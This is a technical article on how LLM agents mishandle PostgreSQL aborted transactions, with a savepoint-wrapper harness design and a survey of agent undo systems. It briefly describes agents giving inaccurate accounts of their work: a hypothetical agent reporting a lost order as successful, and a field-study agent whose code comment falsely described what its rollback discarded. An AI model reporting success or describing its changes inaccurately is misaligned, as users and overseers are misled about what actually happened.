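The tag is available here because the program sent COMMIT through `execute`, which returns a cursor with the server's reply. `conn.commit()` returns nothing, so a harness that uses it should read the transaction status just before the call.

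### Five mistakes an agent can make

The examples below all start at the same point in Lee's order. The savepoints step_1, step_2 and step_3 exist, the stock update for A has failed, and the status is E. The correct command is `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_2`.

Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, documented one of the five mistakes in an agent's work, a full rollback that destroyed work the program still needed. The other four are inferred from PostgreSQL's rules. Bytebase's guide describes conventional programs that make several of them, so they are plausible, but it doesn't show how often agents make them.

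#### The agent takes 25P02 for a new fault

The agent reads the constraint error, correctly decides to switch to B, and sends the new line without rolling back:

```sql
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'A';
-- ERROR 23514: new row for relation "stock" violates
--              check constraint "stock_quantity_check"
```

INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity) VALUES (501, 'B', 3);
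-- ERROR 25P02: current transaction is aborted, commands ignored
--              until end of transaction block

SELECT quantity FROM stock WHERE item = 'B';
-- ERROR 25P02: the same message
```

The INSERT is correct, but a model that treats it as faulty may rewrite it, look for a missing permission or attribute the error to a lock on B. Every query it sends to investigate fails in the same way, which can look like evidence that B is the problem. The database is unharmed, but the agent may use up its tool calls and tell Lee that neither item is available, even though the shop has 10 units of B.

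The mistake is more likely when the original error never reaches the model. Suppose the harness tries to write an audit row inside the agent's transaction, the write fails, and the harness catches the exception and continues. The model's next statement then fails with 25P02 even though it is valid, and nothing in the conversation explains why. Bytebase describes the same fault in web frameworks that catch a database error without rolling back, and recommends logging the original error because 25P02 is only a symptom. A harness should also keep the original error and show it to the model next to any 25P02.

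Putting the rollback in the same tool call as the risky statement doesn't help. Suppose the model sends this as one message:

```sql
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'A';
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_2;
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, the server stops processing a message at the first error, so it never reaches a rollback later in the same message. In the documentation's example, one message contains BEGIN, a division by zero and ROLLBACK, and the session remains in a failed transaction.

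Reversing the order causes a different problem. PostgreSQL checks the syntax of the whole message before it runs any of it. If the model sends the partial rollback followed by an INSERT with a misspelt keyword, neither runs, and the transaction stays in the aborted state. A misspelt table name passes the syntax check, so the rollback runs, the INSERT fails, and the transaction is aborted again. The model's SQL looks nearly identical in the two cases, which makes it hard to tell whether the rollback ran. Sending the rollback in its own message removes that ambiguity.

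#### The agent rolls back everything and goes on using order 501

The agent recognises 25P02 and sends a plain ROLLBACK. The server accepts it, and the error disappears. So does order 501, but the number is still in the model's conversation:

```sql
ROLLBACK;
-- ROLLBACK

UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'B';
-- UPDATE 1

INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity) VALUES (501, 'B', 3);
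-- ERROR 23503: insert or update on table "order_lines" violates
--              foreign key constraint "order_lines_order_id_fkey"
-- DETAIL: Key (order_id)=(501) is not present in table "orders".
```

The foreign key, a rule that every order line must belong to an existing order, stops the INSERT but doesn't affect the stock update. If the connection is in autocommit, that update became permanent as soon as it succeeded, and the shop has taken three units of B out of stock for an order that doesn't exist.

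Other statements fail less visibly. `UPDATE orders SET customer = 'Lee, A.' WHERE order_id = 501` returns `UPDATE 0` and no error, so a model that checks only for errors will treat the step as done. Without the foreign key, the database would accept the new line even though it belonged to no order.

The risk is worse if the shop takes its order numbers from a table instead of a sequence, because the next customer may receive number 501 after the full rollback. If the agent then adds its line for B, the line goes into that customer's order without violating any constraint.

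If the agent now tries to return to a savepoint, it gets a code that is easy to confuse with the earlier one:

```sql
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_2;
-- ERROR 25P01: ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT can only be used in transaction blocks
```

The code 25P02 means a transaction is open and needs a rollback, while 25P01 means no transaction is open, so there is nothing to roll back.

#### The agent commits and reports success

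The agent treats the failed stock update as minor and sends COMMIT. PostgreSQL returns the tag ROLLBACK. Many SQL tools replace a reply without rows with a message like "Query executed successfully", so the agent tells Lee that order 501 is on its way. But the database has no order 501, and the stock is still 2 and 10.

Bytebase's guide correctly notes that COMMIT also clears the aborted state. This makes the mistake more convincing to an agent, because the statements that failed a moment ago now work. The agent would notice the loss if it queried order 501 and found no rows, but nothing prompts it to check.

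The harness can make the same mistake without any COMMIT from the model. Psycopg's connection block commits when the block ends normally and rolls back when an exception leaves it. That is a good safeguard in conventional programs. A harness, however, normally catches database errors in order to pass them to the model as text:

```python
with psycopg.connect(dsn) as conn:
    while (call := next_tool_call()) is not None:
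        try:
            result = conn.execute(call.sql).statusmessage
        except psycopg.Error as error:
            result = str(error)          # the model receives the error as text
        send_to_model(result)
# No exception left the block, so Psycopg sends COMMIT here.
```

If the last tool call failed, Psycopg sends COMMIT in the aborted state, the server rolls everything back, and the program exits normally. If the model had instead recovered with a partial rollback and then stopped halfway, the same code would commit a half-finished order. Reaching the end of the block is a poor sign of success, since it only shows that the model stopped making calls.

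#### The agent continues in autocommit or on a new connection

Many programs reconnect after a database error. The new connection has status I and accepts every statement, which looks like a recovery, but it has no savepoints and cannot see order 501.

If the harness closed the old connection, the server discarded order 501. If the old connection is still open, the order remains there, uncommitted, because the savepoints protected it. If the agent then tries to insert an order numbered 501 by hand on the new connection, the statement hangs without an error until the old transaction ends.

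The driver's setting determines what happens to the remaining steps. In autocommit mode, each step commits separately, so another error leaves a half-finished order in the database. With Psycopg's default setting, the first statement opens a new transaction and every step appears to succeed, but closing the connection without a commit discards them all. Psycopg's documentation gives an example of a new user losing an INSERT this way.

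Coding agents can fall into this trap before anything fails. They often run database commands through a shell, and each call to `psql -c` opens a new connection:

```text
psql -c "BEGIN"                                       BEGIN
psql -c "INSERT INTO orders (customer)
         VALUES ('Lee')"                              INSERT 0 1
psql -c "ROLLBACK"                                    WARNING:  there is no transaction in progress

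ROLLBACK
```

The first call opened a transaction, which ended when that call's connection closed. The INSERT ran in autocommit, so the order is permanent. Apart from the warning, the replies are identical to those from a transaction that worked and rolled back properly.

A shared connection pool can cause the opposite fault. If a harness returns a connection in the aborted state, the next task to borrow it may fail with 25P02 on its first statement. Poolers handle this differently. According to Psycopg's guide, PgBouncer, a common pooler for PostgreSQL, discards connections left inside a transaction. Bytebase suggests running DISCARD ALL, which resets the session, whenever a program returns a connection. DISCARD ALL cannot run inside a transaction block, so the harness has to send ROLLBACK first.

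#### Parallel tool calls share one broken transaction

Models can request several tool calls in one reply, and some harnesses run them at the same time. If the calls share a connection, they also share its transaction. Suppose the model asks to update A's stock, look up Lee's address and look up B's price in one reply. If the update fails, queries that reach the server after it also fail, with error 25P02, but queries that arrived before it succeed. Depending on timing, the same three calls can return one error on one run and three on the next.

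Savepoints don't separate parallel calls, and they can make matters worse. Suppose the harness runs two calls on one connection. Call X takes A out of stock, and call Y adds a line for B:

| Order of arrival | Call | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | SAVEPOINT call_x | Success |
| 2 | Y | INSERT line for B | Success, line 9002 |
| 3 | X | UPDATE stock of A | Error 23514 |
| 4 | X | ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT call_x | Success, but line 9002 is gone |

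Call X handled its own error properly, but in doing so it removed the line that call Y had already reported to the model as saved. No later message corrects that report, and the commit will succeed without the line.

Giving each call its own connection doesn't solve the problem, because the calls would no longer share a transaction. Calls in the same transaction have to run one after another. A wrapper in the harness can enforce this order and prevent most of the other mistakes.

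### A field study of an agent's database fixes

Pinto studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a large technology company he doesn't name, where it worked on a system that sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and e-mail. The study covers eight database incidents in ten days and draws on 27 agent sessions with about 3,000 tool calls, roughly two thirds of them shell commands. An open-weights DeepSeek model handled about 79 percent of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17 percent. Pinto compared the session transcripts with deployment records and the history of code changes.

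The agent was writing application code, not carrying out its own steps inside an open transaction. It had no direct access to the production database, so a person ran its 28 read-only queries. The study is therefore evidence of how an agent understands rollbacks and savepoints when it programs with them, which is close to the situation in Lee's order but not the same.

Transactions, locks or rollbacks played a part in at least five of the incidents:

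| Incident | What was wrong | First fix | Later fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory exhaustion | Servers ran out of memory, and an error handler read an object after a rollback | More memory, which stopped the crashes | The team postponed the full repair |
| Summary lock | One part of a task waited for a row that another part had locked | An earlier commit, which didn't help | Code that no longer held the lock |
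| Pair lock | An unlock command failed, and no code checked its result | A check of the result | An open transaction, which kept the lock on one connection |
| Early commit | The program saved a message queue before a later step had run | A savepoint instead of the commit | None needed |
| Deadlock retry | The agent's retry rolled back the whole transaction | The retry itself was the faulty fix | A retry inside a savepoint |

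The other three were about a task that disappeared from an operator's screen, a limit that slowed sending, and a process that deleted rows another process was about to update.

In the deadlock incident, the agent wrote a retry that called `rollback()` between attempts so that one stage of the program, called orchestration, could survive a deadlock. This full rollback also wiped the previous stage's uncommitted work, much as a plain ROLLBACK in Lee's order would remove order 501 along with the bad line. The agent had written in a code comment that it would discard only orchestration's own state. The program's objects still referred to the lost data, and the next attempt to read one raised an error. The agent replaced the rollback with `begin_nested()`, which sets a savepoint in SQLAlchemy, the Python database library the system used.

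Pinto classed the false comment as a reasoning error, since the library's documentation contradicts it. He also found that the application's log had cut off PostgreSQL's deadlock report, so the agent couldn't see which transactions had blocked each other. It chose to recover from the deadlock because it couldn't remove the cause. In all five incidents that depended on programs running at the same time, Pinto found that the agent's first diagnosis or fix was wrong and that it lacked some information about the live system. In four of the five, it had also made a reasoning error.

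The agent resolved the early-commit incident more easily, with a fix that worked the first time. The program committed its queue of messages before orchestration ran. If orchestration then failed, another process would pick up the leftover rows and send them without the usual checks, and a customer might receive the same message twice. The agent put both stages inside one savepoint, so a failure in either would undo both. Pinto doesn't say who wrote the original commit, so the incident is better evidence that savepoints can fix early commits than that agents make them.

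The study cannot give a rate for any of these errors. It covers one team and one system over ten days, and Pinto didn't count the times the agent handled a rollback correctly. He took part in the events, directed the agent and classified the data alone. He also didn't record which model produced which idea, so a stronger model might have avoided the faulty retry. An AI agent had built the first version of the system, which may have left it with more faults of this kind than usual. Pinto proposes replaying the same incidents with the same model, with and without better access to the live system.

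The savepoint in the deadlock fix protects the earlier work, but it may not end the deadlock. If the other transaction is waiting for a row that the program locked before the savepoint, the partial rollback doesn't release that lock, and the retry can run into the same deadlock. The program then has to roll back to an earlier savepoint or restart the whole transaction.

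## How to wrap each tool call in a savepoint

A harness can prevent most of these mistakes by sending every tool call through a wrapper function that sets a savepoint and runs the model's SQL. If the SQL fails, the wrapper rolls back to the savepoint so the transaction is usable again, then returns the error. Later calls shouldn't fail with 25P02, and the model doesn't have to choose a rollback command while diagnosing the error.

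### The procedure

In this pseudocode, "send" means sending one message to the server and waiting for the reply. The harness keeps a list, `marks`, of the savepoints it can still return to.

```text
start_task:
    conn   := a connection reserved for this task
    send BEGIN, then SET LOCAL for the task's limits
    marks  := empty list
    number := 0

run_call(sql):                            # one call at a time
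    if sql contains a transaction command:
        return "refused; nothing sent, transaction unchanged"

    number := number + 1
    mark   := "step_" + number
    send SAVEPOINT mark

    try:
        result := send sql
    on error e:
        if the connection is gone:
            return "whole task lost", e
        if e requires a new transaction:
            send ROLLBACK
            return "whole task undone", e
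        send ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT mark
        send RELEASE SAVEPOINT mark
        return "this call undone", e, marks

    add mark to marks                     # or send RELEASE SAVEPOINT mark
    return result, "not yet committed"

undo_to(n):                               # n is an earlier successful call
    if step_n is not in marks:
        return "refused"
    send ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_n
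    send RELEASE SAVEPOINT step_n
    remove step_n and all later marks from marks
    return the calls undone and the calls that still stand
```

In Lee's order, calls 1 and 2 succeed and leave the savepoints step_1 and step_2. Call 3 fails on the stock constraint, so the wrapper rolls back to step_3. The transaction is usable again and still contains order 501 and line 9001. Line 9001 is wrong, and removing it takes a separate decision to call `undo_to(2)`.

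The automatic rollback discards no work the agent could have kept, because the server has already aborted everything since the savepoint that the wrapper set just before the call.

After an error, the wrapper has to send the rollback before any other statement. Soos (2024), in *How to cleanup transaction after statement_timeout aborts a query?*, told PostgreSQL's mailing list that even ROLLBACK was failing with 25P02 in a client library he was developing. The library sent a SET command for the timeout before each statement, including the ROLLBACK, and the server had rejected the SET. A harness that logs to the same database or tests the connection before each statement can fail in the same way.

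A savepoint still exists after a rollback to it, so when a call fails, the wrapper rolls back to the savepoint and then releases it. Otherwise ten failed attempts would leave ten useless savepoints open. After a successful call, the wrapper can keep the savepoint or release it, depending on how far back the agent may need to go when it replans. The wrapper names savepoints with a counter that never repeats, because names written by the model could repeat. PostgreSQL also truncates names longer than 63 bytes, so two long descriptions could become the same savepoint name.

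The wrapper should roll back after every exception, including those raised by the harness itself. Suppose the server inserts a row, but the harness then raises an exception while converting the reply to text. If the wrapper reported a failure and left the row in place, the model would probably insert it again.

### What the model should receive after an error

PostgreSQL's own error text describes only the failed statement. The model also needs to know what has happened to its earlier work. For call 3, the wrapper could return this:

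```text
CALL 3 FAILED
Error        23514 check_violation
             new row for relation "stock" violates check constraint
             "stock_quantity_check"
             Failing row contains (A, -1).
Undone       call 3: UPDATE stock
Still stands call 1: INSERT orders       returned order_id 501
             call 2: INSERT order_lines  returned line_id 9001
             Nothing is committed yet.
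Next         The transaction is open and accepts statements.
             undo_to(2) would also remove call 2.
             undo_to(1) would also remove calls 1 and 2.
```

The harness can assemble this without understanding the task because it has the server's error fields, the text of each call, the values from each RETURNING clause and its list of marks. The error has to be the original one, not a later 25P02.

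The list of surviving calls is meant to stop the model from sending a full rollback or creating the order again. It also shows line 9001 to the model when the model should notice that the line is wrong.

After `undo_to(2)`, the reply should state that line 9001 no longer exists, because the number is still in the conversation. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a more thorough method that restores the agent's context along with its environment and adds a memory of the failed attempt. Deleting the failed attempt from the conversation without adding such a memory would be risky, because the model could repeat the same step.

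### Who should control the savepoints

The harness can set and use savepoints automatically, as described above. It can also let the model issue the savepoint commands itself, or give the model an undo tool.

A model that writes its own SAVEPOINT commands can place them where they suit the task. In Lee's order, it could set one savepoint before both the order line and the stock update, since neither is useful without the other. This needs only a plain SQL tool, and the trace contains every command. But the model has to set the savepoint before it knows whether it will need one, and after an error its next statement must be the right rollback. Pinto's deadlock incident, in which the agent chose a full rollback, shows that a capable coding agent can get this wrong. Each recovery also takes an extra model reply before useful work resumes.

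An undo tool covers a different case, where every statement succeeded but the plan was wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes one for long agent tasks. The tool takes one argument, the reason for going back, and the surrounding system carries out the rollback because the tool cannot itself change the environment. The prompt suggests calling it when recent actions repeat without progress, contradict earlier verified findings or rest on an assumption the model now believes is wrong, and a reminder follows at every step. For a database task, `undo_to` also takes a call number, because the harness cannot determine from the SQL that line 9001 belongs with the failed stock update. An undo tool still depends on the model's judgment, and the model may not realise it has gone wrong or may discard good work because it misread a result.

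PostgreSQL's developers have long argued about whether the database should recover from errors automatically. In Paesold's *Rollback on Error*, a user asked why the server has no mode that sets a savepoint before each statement. Peter Eisentraut answered that such a mode is "dangerous in noninteractive mode", because a program could send a whole transaction and have some of its statements left out. In *feature request*, Grittner gave the example of a script that copies a table with CREATE TABLE AS and then drops the original. If the copy fails and the script continues, the data is lost.

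That objection applies to a wrapper whenever the model sends further statements before seeing the result of the last one. It is much weaker when the model reads each result before choosing the next call. The wrapper should therefore stop at the first error in a batch and list the remaining calls as unrun in its reply.

For most agents, the best arrangement is to roll back a failed call automatically and provide an undo tool for going back further. The automatic rollback discards only work that couldn't have been kept anyway, so it doesn't require a decision from the model. Going back further discards usable work, and only the model has enough information about the task to propose that. This recommendation is based on PostgreSQL's rules, not on a measured comparison of the three designs.

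Some agents don't need savepoints. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that translates questions into PostgreSQL queries and runs them over a read-only connection. The system rolls back the whole transaction after every failed query, which is simple and safe because the transaction contains no changes to lose.

### GoEx and later systems for undoing agents' actions

The idea of undoing a model's database work with a transaction dates back at least to April 2024, when Patil, Zhang and colleagues, in *GoEx*, presented a program for running actions that a language model generates. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand. Reviewing results afterward only works if the person can undo them.

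GoEx offers two ways to undo a database operation. With "reversal", the model writes a second operation that should cancel the first. GoEx can test the pair in a container, on a miniature database that the model also generates, because copying the real one would take too many resources. Other users don't have to wait, but the reverse operation may be wrong. With "versioning", GoEx holds the transaction open until the user chooses to commit or roll back. The database guarantees the undo, but performance is worse than with reversal.

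GoEx rolls back the whole transaction. Patil and colleagues suggested grouping actions and defining checkpoints between the groups, but their two database policies don't include savepoints. The wrapper above applies the versioning idea to single steps.

Several later systems developed the reversal idea. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it constructs a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS has an undo agent with a stack of the actions taken so far. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that it is often too late to write the reverse operation after the action. For example, once DROP DATABASE has run, there is nothing left to rebuild the data from. Every CoAgent tool therefore saves whatever the reversal will need before it acts, such as a dump of the schema and rows. CoAgent labels e-mail and payment tools "unrecoverable" and delays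 calls to them.

Other systems hold effects back until the work has passed its checks. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats each cycle of exploring, running and validating as a unit that the system can discard without touching committed data. *Atomix* (2026) separates running a tool call from settling it, so an e-mail or a message to another service can be delayed. In *Cordon* (2026), the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, and rollback accounted for 2.9 percent of the measured recovery time. Most of the rest was spent running the failed step and checking that the task could continue. These figures are for Cordon's rollback mechanism, not PostgreSQL's.

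*Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot of the agent's whole sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, after each tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, this added about 1 percent to the running time, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots. The snapshots cover files and processes, which savepoints do not. But a savepoint is the right tool for a production database that other people are using at the same time, because a sandbox snapshot cannot rewind it.

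### Conditions the wrapper depends on

#### One connection for the whole task

The harness has to reserve a connection before BEGIN and keep it until the final COMMIT or full rollback.

Even then, a separate pooler between the harness and the server can interfere. PgBouncer has three modes. In session mode, a client keeps one server connection until it disconnects. In transaction mode, it keeps the connection only until the transaction ends. Savepoints work in both, although transaction mode doesn't preserve session settings or session-level advisory locks from one transaction to the next. Statement mode doesn't allow multi-statement transactions.

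The way a driver sends savepoints can also cause problems. *autosave=always jdbc option & it only sends query SAVEPOINT PGJDBC_AUTOSAVE and hangs* (Svec, 2024) describes an application that stopped responding when the Java driver sent automatic savepoints through another pooler, Pgpool-II. Tatsuo Ishii traced this to the driver, which sent SAVEPOINT as a simple query before it had closed the preceding exchange with the server. A builder should therefore test a failing call and its rollback through the pooler the agent will use in production.

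A short query can confirm that the transaction is still the original one:

```sql
SELECT pg_current_xact_id();    -- run after BEGIN and again before COMMIT
```

The function returns the identifier of the top-level transaction, even inside a savepoint. If the two identifiers differ, the task's transaction has ended and another has begun.

#### One call at a time

The wrapper needs a lock that it holds from the SAVEPOINT statement until it has kept or released the savepoint. Without the lock, the statements of two calls can interleave, as those of calls X and Y did, even if the driver lets only one statement at a time use the connection.

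If one reply contains three tool calls, the wrapper runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Read-only lookups that don't depend on the task's uncommitted rows can run in parallel on other connections.

#### Several statements in one call

One savepoint covers the whole call, however many statements it contains. If the third statement fails, rolling back to the savepoint also undoes the first two, and the message to the model has to include this.

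Grouping related statements in one call can be useful. If Lee's agent had sent the order line and the stock update in a single call, the automatic rollback would have removed both, including line 9001. A tool called `add_order_line` that does both is better still, because the model can't separate them. The tool designer decides what counts as a single step, and therefore how much each savepoint covers. If a call contained twenty unrelated statements, a typing error in one would lose the other nineteen as well.

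#### No transaction commands in the model's SQL

A COMMIT or plain ROLLBACK in the model's SQL would end the task's transaction without going through the wrapper. Libraries have the same problem. In the report *Misleading exception triggered on session.commit() low-level error*, a program using SQLAlchemy and MySQL opened a savepoint through the library and then sent `rollback` as raw SQL. When the library later tried to return to its savepoint, it got an error that `sa_savepoint_1` did not exist. The project's owner closed the report and declined to fix the problem.

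Searching the SQL for the words COMMIT and ROLLBACK is a poor filter. It misses END and ABORT, which PostgreSQL accepts as synonyms. It also rejects harmless queries, such as a search for a customer note containing the word "commit". COMMIT AND CHAIN is particularly awkward because it commits and immediately opens a new transaction, so the status letter doesn't change.

A harness can detect transaction commands more reliably with libpg_query, a library that packages PostgreSQL's own parser. The parser labels every transaction command as the same type of statement, however it is spelled, so the wrapper can refuse that type. The type includes SAVEPOINT, RELEASE and ROLLBACK TO, which would put the harness's list of savepoints out of date, and PREPARE TRANSACTION, which detaches the transaction from the connection.

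Stored procedures need no extra filter. A procedure can contain COMMIT, but PostgreSQL raises an error if the procedure runs it inside a transaction that the client opened with BEGIN. The wrapper handles this error like any other failed call.

When the wrapper refuses a command, its reply should name the alternative, such as `undo_to` for a rollback. The refused command never reaches the server, so the transaction remains usable and the model can make another call.

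### Ready-made mechanisms

Several clients and libraries already set savepoints automatically. They differ in how much work each savepoint covers and whether it remains after a success.

| Mechanism | One savepoint covers | After success | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| psql, ON_ERROR_ROLLBACK | Each statement | Released | Rolls back to it, prints the error and continues |
| JDBC, `autosave=always` | Each query | Kept, unless `cleanupSavepoints` is on | Rolls back to it and raises the error |
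| Psycopg, nested `transaction()` | A block of Python code | Released | Rolls back to it and raises the error |
| SQLAlchemy, `begin_nested()` | A block of Python code | Released | Rolls back to it, marks changed objects as out of date and raises the error |
| PL/pgSQL, EXCEPTION clause | A block inside a function | Subtransaction ends, changes stay | Undoes the block and runs the handler |

Without psql's ON_ERROR_ROLLBACK option, an error rolls back the transaction, although the name suggests that the option causes this. In *xmin and ON_ERROR_ROLLBACK*, fluca1978 (2017) describes being confused by the option after forgetting that a startup file had switched it on. The value `interactive` limits it to sessions in which a person types the commands. With `on`, it also applies to scripts, so a script that an agent runs through the shell can skip a failed statement and commit the rest, which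 is the risk Eisentraut and Grittner warned about.

Fujii explains in *Fix psql's ON_ERROR_ROLLBACK so that it handles COMMIT AND CHAIN* that psql releases its temporary savepoint after each successful query, except after RELEASE, ROLLBACK or COMMIT AND CHAIN, which have already destroyed it. psql keeps the temporary savepoint after the user runs SAVEPOINT, because releasing it would also remove the user's savepoint.

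**JDBC.** The Java driver doesn't make that last exception. According to pgJDBC's *Initializing the Driver*, `cleanupSavepoints` releases the automatic savepoints so that thousands of queries don't exhaust memory on the server. Bouda (2024), in *BUG #18294*, found that this setting, combined with `autosave=always`, makes manual savepoints disappear:

```sql
SAVEPOINT PGJDBC_AUTOSAVE;           -- sent by the driver
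SAVEPOINT save_test_01;              -- sent by the program
RELEASE SAVEPOINT PGJDBC_AUTOSAVE;   -- driver again; removes both
ROLLBACK TO save_test_01;            -- ERROR: savepoint does not exist
```

Dave Cramer replied that this follows from PostgreSQL's release rule and that he wasn't sure how to solve it. David G. Johnston suggested that the driver could stop protecting statements that set manual savepoints. A Java harness with its own wrapper should leave `autosave` at `never`. EDB's version of the driver can have EDB's server protect statements instead, and with `autosave=server` it rejects connections to servers that lack this feature.

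**Psycopg.** A `transaction()` block opens a transaction if none is active and sets a savepoint if one is. This makes a short wrapper possible:

```python
with psycopg.connect(dsn, autocommit=True) as conn:
    with conn.transaction():                   # BEGIN
        for call in calls:
            try:
                with conn.transaction():       # SAVEPOINT
                    result = conn.execute(call.sql)
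            except psycopg.Error as error:     # already rolled back to the savepoint
                report_failure(call, error)
            else:                              # already released
                report_success(call, result)
    # COMMIT, unless an exception left the outer block
```

`autocommit=True` is the safer setting here, although it looks wrong. Without it, an earlier SELECT on the same connection would open a transaction, so the outer block would only set a savepoint and never commit. Psycopg's guide mentions that several experienced developers prefer autocommit with explicit transaction blocks for this reason.

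The example handles failed calls well, but it releases each savepoint as soon as the call succeeds. In Lee's order, it could not return to the point before line 9001, so the agent would have to delete the line itself. Psycopg's `Rollback` exception can undo an outer block, but only while the program is still inside it. To support `undo_to`, a harness has to send the savepoint commands itself, as in the pseudocode. Real code also needs a check before the outer block ends and commits.

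The **SQLAlchemy** library keeps Python objects that mirror database rows. Before setting a savepoint, `begin_nested()` writes all pending changes to the database, even if automatic writing is off. According to SQLAlchemy's *Transactions and Connection Management*, this lets the library reload the correct earlier values after a partial rollback. After the rollback, the library marks only the objects changed since the savepoint as out of date, and the program can keep using the others.

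In SQLAlchemy 2.0, `session.commit()` always commits the outermost transaction, whereas in 1.x it could end just the nested one. An agent that writes code in the 1.x style may therefore commit the entire task when it means to release a savepoint.

For agents that write Python instead of SQL, a SQLAlchemy recipe intended for test suites can guard against the agent's code committing the transaction. The harness opens the real transaction and gives the agent's code a session with `join_transaction_mode="create_savepoint"`. A `session.commit()` in that code then affects only a savepoint, so the harness can still discard everything. The recipe doesn't stop a COMMIT that the code sends as raw SQL.

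**PL/pgSQL.** A function can handle its own errors inside the database. This one performs the last two steps of Lee's order as a unit:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION add_order_line(p_order bigint, p_item text, p_quantity integer)
RETURNS text LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity)
    VALUES (p_order, p_item, p_quantity);
  UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - p_quantity WHERE item = p_item;
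  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'no stock record for item %', p_item;
  END IF;
  RETURN 'line added';
EXCEPTION WHEN check_violation THEN
  RETURN 'not enough stock; no line added';
END $$;
```

If the stock is too low, the server undoes both statements and returns the second text as an ordinary result. The harness treats the call as successful, so the text must make the failure plain. Errors not listed in the handler, including the missing stock record, still reach the wrapper.

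The mailing-list thread *A block containing an EXCEPTION clause is significantly more expensive* quotes PostgreSQL's manual as saying that such a block has much more overhead to enter and leave than an ordinary one, and that after an error the function's local variables keep their values even though the database changes are rolled back.

Functions work well for operations that the developers know in advance, but the wrapper is more practical for SQL that the model writes as it goes. In the thread that Soos started, Laurenz Albe warned against setting a savepoint before every statement because it hurts performance. The wrapper sets one per tool call, and a model usually takes seconds between calls, so a single agent sets savepoints far less often than the fast loops where the slowdown is most noticeable.

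### Which errors allow a retry from the savepoint

The wrapper can restore the transaction after most errors, but retrying the call doesn't always make sense. The error code is usually enough to decide whether to retry.

| Error | Usual codes | Continue from the savepoint? | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated check, foreign key or not-null rule | 23514, 23503, 23502 | Yes | The model changes the step |
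| Syntax error, unknown name, missing permission | 42601, 42703, 42P01, 42501 | Yes | The model corrects the SQL or chooses a permitted step |
| Duplicate key or exclusion conflict | 23505, 23P01 | Usually | The model reads the current data and picks a new value |
| Statement or lock timeout | 57014, 55P03 | Yes | The model narrows the query, or the harness waits and retries |
| Deadlock | 40P01 | Only if the conflicting locks came after the savepoint | The harness retries once, then goes further back |
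| Serialization failure | 40001 | No | Full rollback, and the model plans the task again |
| Session-ending timeout | 25P03, 25P04 | No, the transaction is gone | New connection, and the task starts again |
| Lost connection or server shutdown | 08006, 57P01 | No, the transaction is gone | New connection, and the task starts again |

If 25P02 appears despite the wrapper, the wrapper has missed an earlier error, and its developers should fix it.

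**Constraint and syntax errors** will recur if the agent sends the same statement again, so the retry has to differ from the first attempt. Duplicate-key errors are a partial exception. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* describes two programs that read the existing keys and then collide by choosing the same new one. At the default isolation level, reading again and choosing another key solves this. At the two stricter levels, repeatable read and serializable, a transaction may not see the other program's row no matter how many times it reads, so a repeated collision calls for a new transaction. The same page advises care with automatic retries of these errors, since the conflict may be permanent.

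**Timeouts.** A `statement_timeout` cancels one statement and puts the transaction into the aborted state, from which the wrapper can roll back to its savepoint. The server ends the whole session if a transaction exceeds `transaction_timeout` or sits idle for longer than `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout`. The idle limit is easy to hit because the transaction is idle whenever the model is generating its next call.

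Driver settings can cause similar problems. The Java driver's `socketTimeout` closes the connection if a reply takes too long, and the driver's documentation mentions using it as a crude limit on all queries. In an agent's harness, one slow SELECT would then lose the whole task's work. The server's `statement_timeout` cancels the slow statement but leaves the connection open. If the harness stops waiting for a reply, the server may still be running the statement, so the harness has to cancel it and wait for the cancellation before it can roll back.

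**Deadlocks.** PostgreSQL breaks a deadlock by cancelling one side, and its manual warns against relying on which side it picks. Suppose it cancels call 5 while the other transaction is waiting for B's row, which the agent locked in call 4. Rolling back to step_5 doesn't release that lock, so retrying call 5 leads to the same deadlock.

If the agent locked the row within call 5, the rollback releases the lock, and a retry will probably work. The harness often can't determine which case applies, so one retry after a short pause is reasonable. If that fails, the harness can return to an earlier savepoint or roll back the whole transaction. Taking locks in the same order everywhere prevents many deadlocks. For example, a tool that changes several items can always process them alphabetically.

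**Serialization failures** occur at the two stricter isolation levels, where PostgreSQL cancels a transaction that conflicts with concurrent ones. At these levels, a transaction keeps the view of the data it had at its first query. If another customer buys some of B after the agent's first query, the agent's update to B's stock fails with error 40001. Rolling back to a savepoint doesn't refresh the view, so the same update fails again.

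PostgreSQL's documentation therefore calls for retrying the complete transaction, including the logic that chose the SQL and the values. According to the documentation, this is why PostgreSQL has no automatic retry. In an agent, the model makes those choices. A harness that replayed the failed transaction's SQL would be using decisions based on old data, such as the choice of B, which may have sold out since. The harness should start a new transaction and let the model read the data and decide again.

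The failed transaction's query results are still in the conversation, and the PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* requires programs to ignore results from a failed serializable transaction. The harness can remove them or label them as invalid. Hermant, citing Grittner, points out in *SSI retry strategy* that any statement except ROLLBACK can fail this way, not just the final COMMIT, so the harness has to expect the error at any point. Several attempts may fail in a row when many transactions compete for the same rows, so the harness needs a limit on restarts.

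When a connection is lost, the server may take a while to notice, and until then the old transaction can keep its locks. The first statements of the new attempt may have to wait for them. The harness should clear its list of savepoints and tell the model every row number that is no longer valid.

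## Choosing which savepoint to return to when the agent replans

When the stock update for item A fails in Lee's order, the wrapper rolls back to the savepoint it set just before that call. The transaction works again, and the agent has to choose new steps. Suppose it decides to supply item B and changes only the step that failed:

```sql
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_3;                               -- sent by the wrapper
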